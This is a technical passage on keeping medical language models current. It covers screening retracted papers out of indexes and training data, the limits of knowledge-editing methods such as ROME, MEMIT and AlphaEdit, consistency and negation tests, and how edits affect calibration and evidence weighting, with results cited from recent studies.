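Each working day, maintainers should compare new retraction records with the documents in their index and the sources in their question bank, matching first by DOI and PubMed number. When a record has neither, they can use the title and year, as Gracia did, and have a person confirm the match. Gracia checked 150 title-and-year matches, and 145 were correct. Preprints need a separate search because they usually have their own DOI. Maintainers should also look for notices of reinstatement so they can restore papers they removed.

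The next decision is whether to exclude a retracted paper or label it. Tay recommends excluding it from ordinary searches, as some products already do. Exclusion is the right default for a question such as "does this drug prevent nausea?", but it works poorly when a user asks about the paper itself. If the search finds nothing, the model may describe the paper from stored knowledge, and the tests above suggest that it would often leave out the retraction. The index should therefore keep the retraction notice and return it whenever a user names the paper.

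If the model cites a retracted paper, the retraction label has to appear in the answer as well as in the database. Tay suggests using ordinary software to add the word "retracted" beside the citation, so that the label appears even if the model omits it. The model should also receive the text of the retraction notice so that it can explain what happened. For uploaded files, the system can read the DOI from the PDF, look it up and warn the user of any retraction before writing a summary.

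Maintainers then need to trace the claims that relied on the paper. They can search for later reviews and guidelines that cite it, but a citation alone doesn't show reliance, since a review might mention a trial only to explain its exclusion. Cochrane gives priority to reviews in which a retracted study contributed results, and maintainers could do the same. Listing the main trials behind each high-risk claim in the question bank would help them quickly find the answers a retraction might affect.

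Citations can also suggest which papers to check first. In *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026), 0.27% of papers that cited one retracted paper were later retracted, compared with 0.035% of papers that cited none. The risk is about eight times as high, but more than 99% of the papers in the first group were not retracted, so excluding the whole group would remove much sound research.

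The last step is to work out what the evidence shows without the retracted study. In its guidance, Cochrane asks review authors to determine how much of the data came from retracted studies, repeat the analysis without those studies, and reassess the certainty of what remains. They have to consider all the retracted studies together, because several small losses can add up. Cochrane sets no threshold for retracting the review itself. When it developed the guidance, some people thought that 15% of the data coming from a retracted study was enough to retract a review, others wanted more than 50%, and others thought the share of data alone would rarely justify retraction.

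A model's maintainers will seldom have the expertise to redo a review, so they will depend on its authors. Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them* reports that just under 1% of Cochrane's 9,500 reviews include retracted papers in their analyses. One of these reviews, on antioxidants for fertility problems, includes seven studies that have been retracted and two more that have expressions of concern. Software flagged the first four retractions in December 2023, and Cochrane added a note to the review a year later. In another review, on fertility treatment for women with polycystic ovary syndrome, the authors found that removing four retracted studies would not change the overall findings.

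Cochrane now adds a note to an affected review as soon as it finds the problem, and replaces the note with a fuller one after the assessment. A model could do the same. Until the assessment is finished, its answers could include a warning that the review includes a retracted trial and that the review's conclusion is being checked. This is better than repeating the conclusion unchanged or dropping a review that may turn out to be sound.

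Cochrane requires authors to do a full update rather than just move a retracted study to the list of excluded studies and republish, partly because a new publication date would suggest that they had also searched for new evidence. Similarly, when maintainers of an index remove a trial from a guideline's list of sources, they should leave the guideline's date unchanged, because the removal doesn't make the guideline more current.

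Cochrane's policy on problematic studies also covers doubtful studies that no journal has retracted. Review authors can use the INSPECT-SR checklist to judge whether a trial is trustworthy, and Cochrane asks them to report suspicions to the journal. When review authors update a review, they may move a study with an expression of concern to a category called "awaiting classification", which keeps it out of the analysis without declaring it false. A similar category would be useful in an index. But maintainers should let people with the right training judge whether a trial is trustworthy, because Thelwall's models readily found "clear errors" in ordinary papers.

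### Why a retraction is harder to apply to weights

Editing a model requires a new answer to write into it, which a retraction often doesn't supply. After the journals withdrew all eight trials of droperidol and dizziness, the review had no evidence on the question. Changing "droperidol does not cause dizziness" to "droperidol causes dizziness" would replace one unsupported claim with another.

Maintainers could instead edit the model to reflect that a particular trial has been retracted. That edit probably wouldn't change much else, since edits almost never updated connected answers in Hase and colleagues' test. A medical model might answer correctly that the trial was retracted but still recommend the treatment because of that trial's findings. The question bank should therefore include a question about the paper and one about the treatment.

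Subtracting a saved edit or removing an adapter helps only if maintainers used it to add the retracted trial's result to the model. The model then returns to its previous answer, which may be sensible if nothing else has changed since. If the model learned the result during its original training, there is no separate change to reverse.

Developers can also try machine unlearning, which is meant to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain text. One method runs ordinary training in reverse, so that each step makes the chosen text less likely. Choosing the text is hard for a retracted trial, because the model may have learned the finding from any of the 13 documents in the example above, or from news reports and textbooks. Unlearning only the trial report would leave what the model learned from the other sources, but unlearning all of them would also remove sound advice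 found in the same reviews and guidelines.

Even successful unlearning could leave the model unable to warn a user who has just found a copy of the paper. It would be more useful for the model to be able to describe the paper, say that it was retracted, and explain what that means for the treatment. Further training on varied documents that cover all three might achieve this, provided the documents keep their expressions of uncertainty. For a single retraction, this would cost far more than labelling the paper in an index, so it makes more sense to collect retractions and include them in the next planned round of training.

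Developers can do more before training begins. Gracia recommends attaching the retraction notice to each affected paper in a training collection, so that whoever builds the next model can drop the paper or mark it. Gracia tested such labels only in prompts, so nobody yet knows how well they would work in training.

### Scoring how well a model handles retractions

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a score for AI systems that write about scientific literature:

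score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) ÷ (all citations that support a claim)

If an answer has no supporting citations, the denominator is set to 1. An answer with 20 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper without a warning, scores 0.95. Mentioning a retracted paper to explain its retraction does not lower the score. The score is easy to calculate from Crossref's data and gives developers a reason to use that data.

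Chauhan acknowledges that a system citing widely from the literature might score about 0.998 without any special care, because retracted papers are rare. With ten supporting citations per answer, that score would mean an average of one retracted paper in every 50 answers. A medical product with thousands of users a day would give many such answers. Chauhan therefore considers the score most useful on disputed topics and those prone to fraud, where retracted papers are concentrated.

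The formula has other weaknesses. An answer with no citations scores a perfect 1, even if the model is repeating a retracted finding from its weights. An answer that cites the three reviews and nine guidelines from the earlier example also scores 1, because none of them has been retracted. Adding citations to unretracted papers reduces the penalty for citing a retracted one. The formula also treats a retracted paper mentioned in passing the same as one that is the only support for a dose, and it doesn't penalise a system that wrongly labels sound papers as retracted.

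A better test would start with questions whose published answers once depended on retracted trials. Maintainers could then count how many of the model's answers still rely on those trials, directly or through a review. They should also test sound papers by the same authors, to measure how often the model wrongly rejects them. Some questions should have conclusions that survived a retraction, as in Cochrane's review of polycystic ovary syndrome, because a model that abandons every answer connected with a retracted paper would get these wrong.

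## Testing whether an edited model contradicts itself

A model's answers are consistent if they can all be true together. An edited model might tell a parent that antibiotics for a urinary infection should last no more than seven days, then tell a pharmacist to supply enough for two weeks. Standard editing scores can miss such contradictions because they mostly cover the edited fact, rewordings of it and facts that should stay the same. Retrieval and further training can also leave contradictions, but most research on the problem concerns editing.

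### Five kinds of consistency

Suppose maintainers edit a model to change its answer on how long to treat a young child's urinary infection from "seven to 14 days" to "seven days or fewer". The model now correctly answers the question used for the edit. The table gives five more tests, with answers from an imaginary model that fails them all.

| Kind | Test question | Answer that fits the edit | Contradictory answer |
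|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | My three-year-old has a UTI. When can she stop the medicine? | After seven days at most | After 10 to 14 days |
| Negation | True or false: "The recommended course is not seven days or fewer." | False | True |
| Reversal | Which childhood infections need antibiotics for no more than seven days? | A list that includes urinary infections | A list that leaves them out |
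| Consequence two steps away | The child takes three doses a day. What is the most a pharmacist should supply? | 21 doses | 42 doses |
| Long answer | Write a leaflet for parents about this infection. | "Seven days or fewer" throughout | Opens with "seven days or fewer" and ends with "finish all 14 days" |

To answer the pharmacist's question, the model has to recall the new limit and multiply it by three. An answer of 42 would suggest that it used the old limit of 14 days. The leaflet takes the most work to score because someone has to check every duration in it.

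A model that outputs "14 days" in every answer is consistent even if the guideline gives a different number, so maintainers should compare each answer with the guideline as well as with the other answers.

### Where the tests came from

Two sets of questions from 2023 established this kind of testing. One of them, RippleEdits, was introduced by Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* and built from 2,000 recent facts and 2,000 invented ones. One example adds a new sibling for the musician Prince. The model should then also name Prince as that person's sibling, and it should include the new sibling when asked about the siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson" or of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Other answers should stay the same, including his mother's name and the fact that Tyka Nelson is his sister. That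 last check matters in medicine, because adding a newly approved drug to a model's list of treatments for ankylosing spondylitis shouldn't remove the older ones.

The researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, three editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, averaged only 38% to 66%. Scores were high on questions that used other names for the same subject and low on questions about logical consequences, especially for well-known subjects. GPT-J edited with ROME answered 53.8% of the logical questions correctly for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, putting the new fact in the prompt scored 29 points higher than ROME.

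Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 of ROME's failures on that model. The model repeated the old answer in only 20.5% of them, declined to answer in 45%, and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in the rest. A test that checks only for the old answer would miss most of these failures.

*MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of two to four facts. If an edit changes Britain's prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change too. GPT-J answered 40.5% of such questions correctly before editing and 7.4% after ROME edits, although it could state the edited fact itself 88.3% of the time. Prompting the edited model to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the chained questions to 19.9%. The scoring was generous, because the researchers asked each question in three wordings and counted it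 as correct if the model answered any of them correctly.

Their own method, MeLLo, did much better by leaving the model's weights unchanged. It keeps the edits in a separate list, has the model split a question into steps, and checks each step against the list.

Editing methods have improved since then, but the newer scores are hard to compare with the old ones. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a method that scored 9.4% higher than the next best on 200 MQuAKE questions, using Llama 3 8B. The scoring was as lenient as CounterFact's, since it only compared the probabilities of the new and old answers. Every method in the comparison also received a list of which connected facts should change and which should not, and maintainers would have to write that list themselves.

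*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains a model on stories built around each new fact and on questions that take several steps of reasoning to answer. The stories helped in every setting tested, which fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that varied documents teach a fact better than paraphrases do.

*Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested editing methods on questions from two medical entrance examinations, with poor results. Edited models typically scored below 50%, had trouble applying the new knowledge to unfamiliar cases, and often lost existing knowledge. A method that adds reasons to each edit improved results by up to 11.3%.

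*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) offers an explanation for why changes spread so poorly to connected facts. A single trained mask that switches off part of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of ROME and MEMIT edits it had not been trained on, which suggests that different edits work through much the same mechanism. The paper concludes that edits suppress the old fact without overwriting it, so connected facts stay as they were.

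### Edits that ignore the word "not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether editing methods account for what a sentence means. In one of their examples, an edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model correctly completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it often also completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

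They ran this test with nine editors, all from the locate-and-edit family, on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model received 2,000 edits from each of four datasets, in batches of 100. They also reversed the test by editing with the "is not" sentence and then asking the ordinary question, and they asked the model whether the edited statement was true or false. The table shows results for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B. The first three numeric columns give the share of answers that matched the edit's target, such as "English".

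| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" | Called the edited statement true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 83.0% | 76.5% |
| zsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 70.9% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 73.2% | 33.5% |
| WikiCounterFact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 36.2% | 65.8% |

If the edits reflected meaning, the second and third columns of figures would be close to zero. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher figures to the editors' search for the smallest change that links the last token of the subject's name to the new answer, which leaves the words in between with little influence. They compare this to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to a photograph of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon.

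The third column is the most worrying for medicine, where many updates are negative. Editing a model with "European urologists no longer recommend sacituzumab govitecan for this cancer" might strengthen the link between the cancer and the drug. Nobody seems to have tested this on medical recommendations, but the risk is a good reason to ask the positive question after every negative edit.

The paper somewhat overstates its case by describing all nine editors as collapsing entirely on all four datasets. On WikiCounterFact, both models gave the edited answer to the "is not" question at most 15% of the time. On that dataset, AlphaEdit scored no lower on true-or-false questions than on ordinary ones with Llama 3 8B, although with Qwen 2.5 7B it scored only 16.8%, against 42.0% on ordinary questions.

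The comparison also lacks an unedited model. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) shows that unedited models sometimes repeat an answer after "not", and do so more often when they were confident in it. An edit makes a model very confident in the new answer, so part of the failure may be a general weakness that editing makes worse.

The nine editors' developers do not appear to have published a direct reply. Work on newer editors addresses some other criticisms, such as poor results in free writing, but good scores on those tests don't show whether an edit still holds when a prompt contains the word "not".

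### Writing the new answer but choosing the old one

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* describes a related failure called surface compliance, in which a model writes the new answer but doesn't pick it from a list. The researchers edited 1,000 zsRE facts into Llama 3 8B with each of three editors. They asked the same questions as multiple choice, with the old and new answers as options, and one version added an "uncertain" option. In some tests, the model first read a passage supporting one of the answers.

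| Model | Wrote the new answer | Chose the new answer | Chose it after reading text that supported the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% | 14.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 5.9% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 15.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit show the problem clearly, but AlphaEdit doesn't, so surface compliance seems to depend on the editor. UltraEdit's poor result is more credible because three of the paper's researchers also developed that editor. The paper goes too far in treating the multiple-choice answer as the model's real belief, since choosing an option is another kind of output. The mismatch is still a contradiction a user could run into.

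AlphaEdit had a different weakness, which appeared when the edited model read text supporting the old answer. It then chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time, less often than the unedited model did. The unedited model had written that text, which may have made it unusually persuasive. Even so, an old leaflet in a retrieval index could override an edit, so maintainers should hide superseded documents before they edit the weights.

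The researchers also edited the same facts three times, to the true answer, then to a false one, then back. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the true answer 79.4% of the time after the first round but 56.8% after the third. When medical advice changes back, restoring a saved copy of the model may work better than another edit, provided maintainers can reapply the other changes made since it was saved.

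### Which neighbouring facts suffer

Under the ROME formula, an edit also changes every other fact by an amount that depends on how close that fact's key is to the edited one. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues measured which other facts an edit damages in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* (2025). They trained small models on artificial worlds of 200 things and 50 kinds of relationship, so they knew every fact each model had learned.

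After a ROME edit, the models kept at least 99% of facts about other subjects that shared the edited relationship, but only 17% to 57% of facts about the same subject. This is because ROME takes its key from the subject's name. Facts with a relationship similar to the edited one were damaged most. In the world built to resemble real knowledge, where a few subjects have many connections, edits to the best-connected subjects did the most damage.

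Editing how long children should take antibiotics for urinary infections therefore probably endangers other facts about those infections, such as which drug to use first and when a child needs a scan, more than it endangers treatment lengths for other illnesses. A locality test with questions only about pneumonia or ear infections could miss the damage. However, Takahashi and colleagues tested only ROME, and each name in their worlds was a single token, so the exact percentages won't apply to a large medical model.

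Any list of neighbouring questions is limited by what its writers think to ask. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, try to avoid this limit with EVK-Bench. They add small random changes to the vectors for a prompt's words, altering the subject, the relationship or the whole prompt. They then feed the altered vectors to the original and edited models and compare the two models' internal states at the last token, giving identical states a score of 100.

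The researchers tested six editors on three models, with 1,000 edits each. AlphaEdit scored 83.3 on Llama 3 8B and 67.7 on GPT-2 XL, although it had successfully edited almost every CounterFact fact on both. ROME scored between 52 and 56 on all three models. Their own editor, which penalises changes on such altered prompts, did slightly better than AlphaEdit, scoring 84.4 on Llama 3 8B.

EVK-Bench needs no written questions, so it can test far more cases than a question bank, but its scores are harder to interpret. The altered vectors may not match any real sentence, and a change in the model's internal state doesn't always change its answer. The test prompts also start from CounterFact facts of the kind being edited, so part of the measured change may be the edit's intended effect. EVK-Bench is more useful for comparing two editing methods than for deciding whether a medical model is safe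 to release.

### How damage builds up

Each edit moves the model's internal vectors a little, and the total movement is the sum of these small movements. Suppose each edit moves the vector behind some unrelated answer by 0.1% of its original length. If the directions are random, 10,000 edits move the vector by about 10% of that length, because many of the movements cancel out. If every edit moves it in the same direction, the total movement is ten times its original length.

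Real edits can do more harm than this arithmetic suggests. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some directions inside a model normally carry very weak signals, so even a small edit can swamp them. Repeated editing also changes which directions are weak. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) links general ability to the few directions in which a weight matrix has its strongest effect, and shows that repeated edits gradually disrupt those directions. AlphaEdit's protection is also imperfect, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that the resulting errors accumulate over a series of edits.

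How soon a model breaks depends on the editing method. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-2 XL had lost all its earlier edits by the 25th ROME edit, and its locality score had fallen to zero. GPT-J edited with MEMIT showed no such loss in the same kind of test. Measuring only edit success can also miss a collapse. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026), three of the five pairings of model and method fell to chance on a general knowledge exam after 1,000 edits, while edit success stayed perfect.

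Some newer editors can make many more edits before the model degrades. Zhang and colleagues report that protecting the strongest directions preserved much of a model's general ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes a group of editors, all sharing a normalisation step, with which early edits make later ones easier. A long series of edits therefore doesn't have to ruin a model, but maintainers can't assume that their combination of editor and model will be stable.

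*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) shows a gap between making 10,000 edits in sequence and making them as a batch. Maintainers who keep the original weights and a full list of edits could take advantage of this at each release by dropping any edit that newer evidence has replaced, then applying the rest to the original model as a batch.

### How a living review carries a change through

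In the earlier example of four heart drug trials, the last trial shrank the apparent benefit from 27% to 7%. A team maintaining a living review would have to change that figure by hand in the abstract, plain-language summary, tables and results. They would also have to rewrite the conclusions, because "the drug prevents heart attacks" no longer fits the numbers. They might miss a place but can search the document for "27%", and an editor can compare the abstract with the tables.

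The old antibiotic limit may affect a model's answers about doses, missed tablets, follow-up visits and what to write in a discharge letter. Maintainers can't search the model for these answers as they would search a document, and editing it doesn't identify them. *MedREK* (2025) points out that revised guidelines and retracted findings often affect several related facts at once, while most medical editing methods handle one at a time. Before editing, maintainers should therefore list every answer that depends on the claim, much as a review author would list the passages to revise. A clinician should help, because many of the connections are obvious only to someone who treats the illness.

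### A release test

Developers can use that list as the first part of a test before they release an edited model. The same test works for a model they have trained further.

| Part | What to ask | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Related questions | All five kinds of consistency, for every answer on the list | Answers match the new guidance and each other |
| Unrelated questions | Other facts about the same illness, the same question about other illnesses, and a random sample | Answers stay the same |
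| General ability | Standard exams, reading tasks and some long answers | No loss beyond normal variation |
| Earlier edits | Every past edit that still applies, or a sample from each batch | The model still gives the edited answer |

For two-step questions, maintainers should also ask about each step separately, as *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) does. An answer of 42 doses could mean that the model no longer gives the seven-day limit when asked for it, or that it gives the limit but doesn't apply it. Only the second is a ripple failure. For true-or-false questions, maintainers should include both true and false statements, so that a model can't pass by always answering "true".

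Earlier edits need retesting after every new batch. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts* gives a model its edits in five batches and, after each one, rechecks all the earlier batches. Its method lost only a little on the older batches, but even a small loss could include an edit to an important dose.

Maintainers should also put every question to an unedited copy, with the same prompt and settings. They should compare the answers item by item, because the edited model can match the unedited copy's total score while failing important questions that copy gets right. Running the unedited copy twice shows how many answers change by chance. If the unedited copy makes mistakes with "not" just as often on facts it knows well, the edit didn't cause the edited model's errors with negation. Those errors still need fixing, but a different editing method won't fix them.

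A hospital that rents a hosted model may not be able to keep a copy of the old version, but it can save that version's answers and compare the new version's answers with them.

No research has established pass marks for such a test. Maintainers would be sensible to block a release if the model contradicts itself about a dose, a duration or who should get a treatment, even if its average score is high. They could log less serious contradictions, such as one about the year a guideline was published, and fix them later.

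A pass applies only to the questions asked. RippleEdits covers only facts within two steps of an edit, and a real consultation can easily go further. A pass also doesn't show that the old answer is gone, since masking part of the weights can bring many old answers back. Liu, Xu and colleagues warn that passing their own tests doesn't prove an edit is based on meaning. An editor tuned on "is not" questions might learn another shortcut, so maintainers should withhold some test questions from whoever builds or tunes the editor.

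## Testing whether confidence still tracks accuracy

A model can pass every consistency test and still assign the wrong confidence to its answers. This matters when a product acts on that confidence. For example, a hospital chatbot might answer a parent directly when the model's confidence is above 80% and pass every other question to a nurse. Parents would then receive wrong answers that a nurse should have checked if an update made the model overconfident, while nurses would spend time on questions the model could have answered correctly if the update made it underconfident.

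Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers measure confidence by the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, by how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, or by the number it states when asked how confident it is. These measures can differ for the same answer, so maintainers should test the one their product uses.

### Three measures on ten answers

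The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over groups of (*n* ÷ *N*) × |*a* − *c*|

Here *n* is the number of answers in the group, *N* is the number overall, *a* is the group's accuracy and *c* is its average confidence. ECE gives the size of the mismatch without its direction, so Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, also use a signed version:

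signed error = sum over groups of (*n* ÷ *N*) × (*c* − *a*)

A positive result means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel out across groups, and the total is the model's average confidence minus its accuracy.

A risk-coverage curve uses a model's confidence only to order its answers. It starts with the most confident answer, then includes the two most confident, and so on until all are included. At each step, the curve plots the error rate among the included answers (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage). The area under the curve (AURC) is roughly the average of those error rates, so lower is better. The table works through ten invented answers.

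| Answer | Confidence | Right? | Error rate down to this answer | Confidence plus 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | Yes | 0% | 88% |
| 2 | 64% | Yes | 0% | 84% |
| 3 | 60% | No | 33% | 80% |
| 4 | 56% | Yes | 25% | 76% |
| 5 | 52% | Yes | 20% | 72% |
| 6 | 28% | No | 33% | 48% |
| 7 | 24% | Yes | 29% | 44% |
| 8 | 20% | No | 38% | 40% |
| 9 | 16% | Yes | 33% | 36% |
| 10 | 12% | No | 40% | 32% |

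With the answers split into two groups, above and below 50% confidence, the upper group has an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 80%, and the lower group has an average confidence of 20% and an accuracy of 40%. Confidence is 20 points below accuracy in both groups, so the ECE is 0.20 and the signed error is −0.20. The AURC is the average of the error rates in the fourth column, 0.25.

Adding 20 points to every confidence makes each group's confidence match its accuracy, so ECE and the signed error fall to zero. The order of the answers doesn't change, so AURC stays at 0.25. If the model answers only the five questions it is most confident about, it gets one wrong both before and after the adjustment.

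An update can also change AURC without changing ECE. Suppose it swaps the confidences of answers 1 and 3, so that a wrong answer has the highest confidence. Each group keeps the same average confidence and accuracy, so ECE stays at 0.20. But AURC rises to 0.40, the average for a random order. Developers who checked only ECE would miss this change, and rescaling the confidences without changing their order could not fix it.

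### Confidence in the edited facts

Hasegawa and colleagues edited ten models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Five were base models, and the other five were the same models after further training on human preferences. They made the edits with ROME, MEND and IKE. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt. The facts came from zsRE and from a set of deliberately false statements based on Wikidata, such as that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. The researchers asked each question in the wording used for the edit and in a new wording, and used the probability of the whole answer as the model's confidence.

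Calibration tended to improve when questions kept their original wording, but on reworded questions it often stayed the same or got worse, because accuracy rose more than confidence did. The table shows ROME's average results on the reworded Wikidata questions.

| | Accuracy before and after | Confidence before and after | Signed error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five base models | 15%, 59% | 12%, 47% | −0.025, −0.114 |
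| Five preference-trained models | 16%, 55% | 22%, 49% | +0.062, −0.054 |

IKE also left most models underconfident. MEND's results varied, and its edits often failed. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that an editor only has to make the new answer more probable than the alternatives, so it can stop well before the model's confidence matches its new accuracy.

Preference training partly offset the problem because the preference-trained models started out overconfident. They shifted by about 12 points, compared with about nine for the base models, but ended up closer to balance.

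Some of this shift comes from how the researchers compared the models. They scored the unedited models on the true answer and the edited models on the false one. The two Qwen models got none of these questions right before editing, and a model that is never right cannot be underconfident. Without the Qwen models, the base models' average shift is about six points. The researchers left repeated editing for later work, so their results don't show whether the gap grows with each edit.

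The hospital chatbot will probably give the new limit on antibiotics when a parent asks in everyday words, but with confidence below the 80% threshold. That wastes a nurse's time but does little other harm. Lowering the threshold for every question would be a poor fix because it would also let through more wrong answers on subjects where the model was already overconfident.

### Confidence about facts nobody edited

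Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested whether editing some facts in a model affects which source it relies on for others. For example, maintainers might make a thousand edits to a model, none of them about asthma. If a parent then asks about asthma and the search returns both the current guideline and an old leaflet, the model has to choose between them and its own stored knowledge.

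The main experiment made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen 2.5 7B and then tested it on 174 facts about other subjects. The unedited model had answered all of these correctly and confidently. Each test question came with a passage that agreed with the model's memory, presented a different answer as a genuine update, stated a false answer plainly, or stated it with an unsupported claim to authority. Anand then compared the probabilities of the two candidate answers:

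margin = log(probability of the competing answer) − log(probability of the remembered answer)

A decision counts as confident when its margin is far from zero in either direction. Sorting the decisions by the size of the margin gives a risk-coverage curve. The table also shows scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which random guessing gets about 0.25.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Rise in AURC |
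|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 0.6250 | 0.005 |
| LoRA, gentle settings | 0.6275 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 0.102 |
| LoRA, aggressive settings | 0.6100 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 0.164 |

The gentle LoRA training did not change the exam score, but AURC rose about 20 times as much as it did with matched noise. The error rate among the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. ECE barely changed, from 0.296 to 0.299, although it seems to have been measured on the general ability tests and not on the decisions about passages. Either way, a developer checking only the exam score and ECE would have seen nothing wrong.

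Gentle LoRA and MEMIT raised AURC by about the same amount, even though Gentle LoRA made the model trust documents less on the typical fact and MEMIT made it trust them more. The damage was therefore not a general shift in how much the model trusted documents. Both methods also reduced the spread of margins across facts by more than a third. That reduction alone would not change AURC, so the edits must also have changed which decisions the model was most confident about.

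### Ruling out ordinary damage

Any large change to a model's weights might make it worse at weighing documents, so Anand added random noise at five strengths for comparison. The strongest noise cut the MMLU score to 0.3725 but raised AURC by only 0.088, less than MEMIT did while leaving the MMLU score at 0.6050. Gentle LoRA did some other damage, raising the model's perplexity from 9.80 to 28.96. But noise that raised perplexity almost as far raised AURC less than gentle LoRA did, even though it severely lowered the MMLU score.

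Another control trained the model on the same prompts, each paired with another prompt's answer. With aggressive LoRA, 100 of these scrambled edits shrank the spread of the margins as much as 100 real ones, so Anand treats the shrinkage as a side effect of fine-tuning. Anand did not run this control with the gentle setting, where some of the harm may also come from training in general. Maintainers would face the harm whatever its cause, but the cause affects whether a better editing method could avoid it.

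The main result also held on the zsRE dataset, with reworded questions, and with test facts that shared neither a subject nor a kind of relationship with the edits. MEMIT's harm came from the combined effect of its changes to five layers. Changing any one layer alone barely affected the spread of the margins, and undoing the change to any one layer reversed only about half of the combined effect. Maintainers therefore couldn't fix the problem by restoring a single layer.

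### What happened with a real search

Anand next built an index containing one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document for each test fact, plus 600 unrelated documents. A fixed search system retrieved three documents for each question, and every edited model received the same three. Accuracy was 0.592 before editing, 0.471 after gentle LoRA and 0.454 after MEMIT. The edited models followed a misleading document on most questions.

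These figures come from a stress test, because the search always returned all three competing documents. A well-kept medical index would hide the outdated document and exclude the misleading one, so the loss would presumably be smaller. The result is still a reason to be careful about combining weight edits with index updates, because editing a model's weights may make it worse at using the index that maintainers rely on for everything else.

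The rise in AURC correctly ranked five saved versions of the model by how much accuracy with retrieval they would lose. It was less useful for single questions. After gentle LoRA, the margin gave some indication of which answers would be wrong, but after MEMIT it predicted errors less well than the model's confidence before editing. The measure can help maintainers choose between two edited models, but they can't rely on it to decide which answers to withhold.

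### Edits that destroyed the model

Three pairings of model and editor fell to chance on MMLU: AlphaEdit on Qwen (0.2750), MEMIT on Mistral 7B (0.2425) and aggressive LoRA on Mistral (0.2125). Their locality scores did not reveal the drop either. AlphaEdit and MEMIT ran with the settings supplied with a widely used editing toolkit, except that they estimated the existing keys from a smaller sample of text.

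Even the order of the edits could matter. When Anand gave AlphaEdit the same 1,000 edits in two other orders, Qwen scored 0.2450 and 0.5175. A developer who had tried only the second of these orders might have concluded that the method was damaging but usable. Developers should therefore run the general exams in their release test on a model that has received the actual list of edits in the order planned for release.

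All of these models have about 7 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently. The size of the effect on Mistral is also uncertain, because applying the same edits in three different orders with gentle LoRA raised AURC by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149. Even the smallest of these rises was more than ten times the largest rise from matched noise. The zsRE test had only 66 facts, so it is better evidence for the direction of the result than for its size.

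Anand's results are compatible with those of Hasegawa and colleagues because they concern different facts and different kinds of confidence. An edited model can have too little confidence in the new antibiotic limit and too much in an old leaflet about asthma. Raising all its confidence levels might help with the antibiotic limit, but they would still rank its decisions about documents as poorly as before.

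### Answers that vary more after an edit

Both of those tests need an answer key. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, presented at ACL 2026, use a measure that doesn't. They ask an edited question in several wordings, several times each, and record how much the answers vary between repeats and between wordings. The average of the two is the model's uncertainty, *U*, and the score is its relative growth:

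growth = (*U* after the edit − *U* before) ÷ *U* before

Single edits with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit increased uncertainty by 12% to 86% in every combination of model and dataset tested. Four other editors, including IKE and ordinary fine-tuning, raised it by 16% to 87%. In one example, an edit changed whether the basketball player Klay Thompson had ever switched teams. The edit got perfect standard scores, but the model then credited his teammate Steph Curry with a championship at the Toronto Raptors, a team Curry never played for.

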